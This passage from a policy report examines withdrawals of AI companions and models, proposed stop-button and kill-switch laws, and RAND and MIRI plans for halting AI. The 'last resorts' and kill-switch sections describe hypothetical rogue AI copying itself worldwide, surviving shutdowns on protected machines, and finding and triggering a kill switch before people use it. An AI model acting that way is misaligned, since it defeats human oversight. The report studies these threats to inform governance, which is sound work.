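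*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies, found by searching four research databases, of people's attachment to AI companions and their reactions when a companion changed or was lost. The reports of anxiety and depression came largely from users' own accounts and online posts rather than clinical diagnoses. The studies could not show that losing a companion caused these problems, since lonely or unhappy people may be more likely to have one. Some users spent more time with other people after the loss. There is good evidence that losing a companion upsets some people badly, but little evidence on whether it causes lasting harm.

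### Protest, notice and substitutes

Companies have sometimes given in to protest, but not reliably:

| Withdrawal | Notice | Restored? |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | After seven weeks, for people who had joined before February |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | About a week | No |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Immediate switch | Within a day, for paying subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | No |
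| Doubao's user-built companions, July 2026 | 11 days | Not while researchers were following it |

In both cases where the company backed down, users had little or no warning, and paying customers were among those who objected. Posts mentioning refunds in the Replika forums rose from 3 to 321. A company that gives notice may already have prepared a replacement or made up its mind, so the notice may not explain why the company did not back down. Notice did not prevent protest either. The #keep4o campaign was busiest around the retirement that OpenAI had announced in advance.

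Notice gave people time to prepare. Scientific American reports that Soulmate's users could say goodbye. Between the announcement and the shutdown, a fifth of the Doubao posts that Ling and Zou followed discussed saving records. But none of these studies compares people who had notice with similar people who did not, so they cannot show how much the warning reduced distress.

Evidence is mixed on whether exporting data helps users. Doubao let users view and save their old conversations for three months after the shutdown, while Alibaba's Qianwen told users to save theirs beforehand. Yuan and colleagues found that some people moved a companion to another service and felt it was still the same. Others found that it had forgotten their shared past or invented events, and one compared the move to losing a lover a second time. Sixth Tone describes a woman who had modelled a Doubao companion on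 her former boyfriend. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version elsewhere, but neither felt the same.

Running a companion on a personal computer would protect it from another company's decision, but requires equipment and technical skill. One RedNote user given this advice replied that they had no computer.

The clearest experimental evidence is about letting users return to the old version. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that the company had updated their app, with about half imagining that the update had made their companion cold and uninterested. In that half, those told they could return to the original scored 39 out of 100 on a measure of mourning, compared with 51 for those who were not. When the imagined update changed nothing, scores were much lower, at 8 without the option to go back and 16 with it. The experiment tested reactions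 to an imagined loss, so a real one might affect people differently.

If a model is shut down because it is dangerous, restoring it would defeat the purpose. A similar but safer substitute might help, and some people may have left GPT-4o because OpenAI offered warmer models. But in more than a quarter of the #keep4o posts that gave a reason, users said nothing available was equivalent. People who wanted help with work would probably find a substitute more easily than those who wanted a particular companion.

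In an emergency there may be no time to give notice or prepare a carefully matched substitute. The operator could still keep old conversations readable after the model stops, as Doubao did, if this does not require running the model. It could also list crisis services in the shutdown announcement instead of leaving that to forum moderators.

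## Untested plans for stopping AI systems

The US government relied on trade rules to stop Fable 5. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed more deliberate ways to stop AI, from a stop button on a single product to a shutdown of the whole internet. Nobody has tried most of these plans on a real system, but past shutdowns can show which of their assumptions are realistic.

### Stop buttons in European and Californian law

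Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the person overseeing a system can stop it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets a loan or helps to run a power grid. For an AI triage tool, a safe state might mean showing a clear message that the tool is off.

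The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law published that July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems like these, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the requirement applies from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Article 14 would mainly help with a fault in one product at one workplace. Staff could stop a tool that was misjudging their patients, but the model behind it might still be serving thousands of other customers. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, add that the act does not deal with AI escaping human control, and they doubt how well its deactivation rule would work in practice. Another article lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to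 restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

California nearly adopted a broader rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant halting a model's training and every copy under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

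The infrastructure clause addressed a real problem, but developers would have found it hard to comply with unless customers had already told them what they used the model for. For instance, a developer could not tell from a software firm's account that the firm served a water company.

### Emergency powers in Britain

British politicians have tried to add shutdown powers to a cyber security bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to cause a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk.

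The amendment also sets some conditions:

- Data centres would have to install the equipment they need to obey an order, and hold regular exercises.
- The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days.
- If officials suspected an operator of breaking the rules and switched off its systems themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to reverse this or award compensation.
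- A data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it reopened.

Unlike SB 1047, the amendment does not mention the harm that a shutdown could do. It counts large-scale disruption to essential services as a catastrophic risk, but closing a big data centre could cause such disruption. The minister might also not know which services a closure would disrupt. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, warning MPs on 16 June that the government does not track how far it depends on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

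In September, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords also wanted such a power, as a "vital safety net". The government rejected the idea about a week later, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model stayed available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, repeating a BBC report). This is a good argument about a model that helps people attack Britain, since attackers could use it from abroad. It is weaker for a faulty model in British hospitals, because stopping its use in Britain would prevent most of the harm to British patients.

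Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

A British kill switch would not protect the country from having the AI it uses switched off from abroad. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covers the objection that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Onwurah made a similar point in June, citing the American order that had cut foreigners off from Fable 5 four days earlier.

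### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

Closing one data centre would not stop an AI system that had copied itself onto computers around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three responses to that situation for RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer considered only options with global reach that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone, which excluded local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

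The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power grids. Each would have its strongest effect over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Many computers might still survive, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold. People could lose the electricity and communications they needed to respond while the AI kept running on protected machines. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

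Shutting down the internet could slow the AI's spread, but it would be much harder than the national shutdowns governments have carried out. Egypt needed only a few companies to cooperate. To stop traffic worldwide, the United States would need to control nearly all the large networks that connect the others, and most of those are probably based abroad.

Nine of the 12 organisations that run the domain name system's central servers have their headquarters in the United States, which seems to make the system an easier target. If the servers were shut down, most lookups would probably keep working for about a day because many computers keep copies of the addresses. A capable AI could also use numerical addresses directly, while most people would struggle to find sites without names.

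Physically disconnecting the internet would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Vermeer thought disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect, along with important groups of undersea cables, could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and large companies' private cables would provide other routes.

Even a successful internet shutdown would leave the AI on every machine it had reached, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet. Facebook's engineers struggled without their own network in 2021, though they had only one company's equipment to repair.

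The third option is to release other software against the AI. One version would spread to the same computers and use up their processing power, while another would find the AI and delete it. Vermeer thought such tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. They might also get out of control themselves. Experience with botnets is mixed. Police deleted Emotet from infected machines, but Mozi survived a similar attempt.

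Vermeer concluded that existing tools probably would not work, and that governments should therefore concentrate on prevention and agree on plans with other countries before a crisis. Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Vermeer's scenario is close to the second kind, so the findings do not apply to every AI emergency. A provider stopping a model that it hosts itself, for example, has a far easier task.

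### A standing ability to halt AI development

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction by default, want governments to prepare much earlier. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional arrangements needed to stop AI development on demand. They would eventually use it for a "Halt", a worldwide ban on developing and deploying the most advanced AI until people could resume safely, which might take decades. They acknowledge that this would be difficult to set up and would delay AI's benefits.

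In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list what governments would need, and distinguish between restricting the training of new models, the use of existing ones, and later changes to them. A ban on training would leave today's services running, so a hospital would lose nothing at first, but the ban would not help if a dangerous model already existed.

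They then grade 35 measures by whether the technology is ready:

| Area | Examples | Ready | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip manufacturing | Inspecting or closing factories | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Use of computing power | Limits on training, monitoring data centres | 2 | 3 | 3 |
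| Oversight of developers | Compulsory reports, protecting whistleblowers, spying | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Spread of models | Securing model files, limiting open release | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI research | Tracking researchers, banning some research | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **12** | **8** |

The grades cover only technology. Closing a chip factory in a way that other countries can verify counts as ready, but the grade doesn't cover whether a government could be persuaded to close one. Most of the plans for a halt that the researchers examined also depend on measures with low readiness.

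Barnett and colleagues say that a halt should preserve AI's benefits and be reversible. But none of the 35 measures would help a hospital or company manage without a model it relied on. If governments had to stop models already in use, they would need a separate plan for those users.

Preventing the theft of model files would make any halt easier, because a provider cannot switch off a stolen copy. In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also recommend better protection for these files.

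### Switching users to an older model

Safe fallback is a proposal to make halts less disruptive by moving users to an older or weaker model that people trust more. Suppose a bank uses a new model to look for fraud, and the provider learns that the model may be helping criminals. The provider warns the bank and sends the bank's requests to the previous model, changing their format if necessary. The bank assigns more staff to check payments until the provider fixes the new model. For some jobs, the substitute would be ordinary software or people.

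The bank and the provider would have to choose and test the substitute in advance. Supporters of safe fallback want regulators to require this, because a provider would pay for the preparations while the public would get much of the benefit.

Ofcom has a similar rule for infrastructure, which requires backup power for landlines. Hospitals also need backup power, and American hospitals must test their generators monthly. Testing matters as much as having a backup. After the data centre fire in South Korea, officials could not use most of their disaster recovery systems.

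Safe fallback already works in part, because when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead. But a small share of requests were blocked, and moving every user at once would be harder.

Computing capacity might not be a problem if the provider could load the older model onto the machines that had run the new one, but it would be if a government closed the whole data centre or users had to move to other companies. Suppose three equally large providers each run at 80% of capacity. If one stops and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each remaining provider faces demand of 120% of its capacity and has to turn away a sixth of its requests. To absorb the loss, all three would normally have to run at no more than two-thirds of capacity, which is expensive.

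The older model may also work poorly with existing instructions and automated tasks, which companies write to suit a particular model, as people at the Pentagon had done with Claude. A weaker model might run the same instructions but make more mistakes, which could be worse than an obvious failure if nobody checked its answers. The provider would also have to keep old models available, although AI companies regularly retire them.

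A replacement model might have the same fault as the model it replaces. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if important institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, they may fail together. Two models from one company may have similar training and safeguards, and run on the same cloud service. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic reported that its older models could write the same code for exploiting a software flaw. If that ability had been dangerous enough to justify a halt, moving users to an older Anthropic model would not have removed the danger.

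A fallback from another company would reduce this risk, but would probably need more changes to customers' software. Customers could find out how many by using the fallback for an hour on a quiet day.

### What exercises have tested

The closest published exercise to an AI shutdown drill is a two-hour tabletop game from RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the game, each designed for 10 to 16 people. Players acted as senior American security officials facing a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer networks worldwide.

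The players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI, so they badly wanted to know who was responsible. They also wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, but said the United States had neither thought such a plan through nor built the capabilities to carry it out. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far.

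The exercise shows what well-informed people felt they lacked, but it did not test whether a halt would work. Nobody had to disconnect a real system or deal with a hospital asking for an exemption. The scenario also began with the AI out of control, so it did not test whether officials would have stopped it earlier on weaker evidence. The withdrawals of Fable 5 and Claude are better tests of an actual halt, though nobody meant them as drills.

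### The case against a ready-made switch

Governments could misuse an off switch for AI. Several have cut off the internet during protests, and they might cut off AI services too once people used them for news or to organise. A company could also face a shutdown for criticising the government. Anthropic accused the Pentagon of this kind of retaliation, and the courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was right.

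Secrecy would make misuse harder to detect. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers wanted the power to order companies in critical sectors to restrict, disable or remove a supplier's products. Ministers would have to name the company that received the order, but not the supplier, and would not have to send the supplier a copy. This secrecy could stop a hostile supplier from interfering before its customers removed its products. But a supplier that did not know about an order could not challenge it or warn other customers.

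Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that a clause the UK government proposed in October would give it wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government said its aim for an amendment that month was to understand AI security incidents and prevent more of them. Detailed rules would come after consultation, which makes it hard for Parliament to judge the powers now.

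Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. They argue that acting early would require less intrusion than trying to control dangerous AI after its release. This argument is persuasive only if such AI is likely to arrive, so people who doubt that have little reason to accept tracking researchers as the lesser harm.

Refusing to give governments new powers to stop AI systems would not prevent misuse, because they can adapt existing powers, as the US government did with export controls. A specific law could at least set limits, such as court review. But court review can also delay a justified halt, as it did when a customer went to court to stop DigiCert from revoking its certificates.

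Someone could also trigger a switch by accident, much as a Facebook engineer disconnected the company's data centres. Automatic switches, which Gruetzemacher proposes for accidental losses of control, risk false alarms. If an alarm were wrong on one day in 1,000 and a real emergency happened once in 50 years, there would be about 18 false halts for every real emergency. Losing ChatGPT for a day would cost roughly $71 million to $1.8 billion, as estimated earlier, so 18 one-day halts would cost $1.3 billion to $32 billion.

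Preventing a catastrophe could be worth the disruption from false alarms, but people might start ignoring or disabling the alarm long before a real emergency. Stock exchanges limit the disruption by keeping their automatic halts short. In March 2020, American exchanges paused trading four times after steep falls in share prices, for 15 minutes each time. A short pause would give an AI provider time to check an alarm before deciding whether to halt the system for longer.

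Attackers might want to use a kill switch too. A Norwegian operator of Chinese-made buses found a remote connection for software updates that someone could, in theory, use to stop a bus. In the June debate, an MP described hundreds of Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark as having kill switches. The connection was an ordinary maintenance feature, but such a feature can create the same risk as a purpose-built switch. Vermeer warns that if software released to fight a rogue AI had a built-in kill switch so that people could stop it afterwards, the AI might find the switch and use it first.

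Attackers could also exploit safe fallback by faking an emergency, which might push every customer onto an older model that was easier to trick. Requiring several people to approve a halt would make both attacks and accidents less likely, but it would slow the response to a real emergency. Providers need similar protection even if governments never build a switch, because an attacker who broke into a provider's systems might be able to disable a model for all of the provider's customers.
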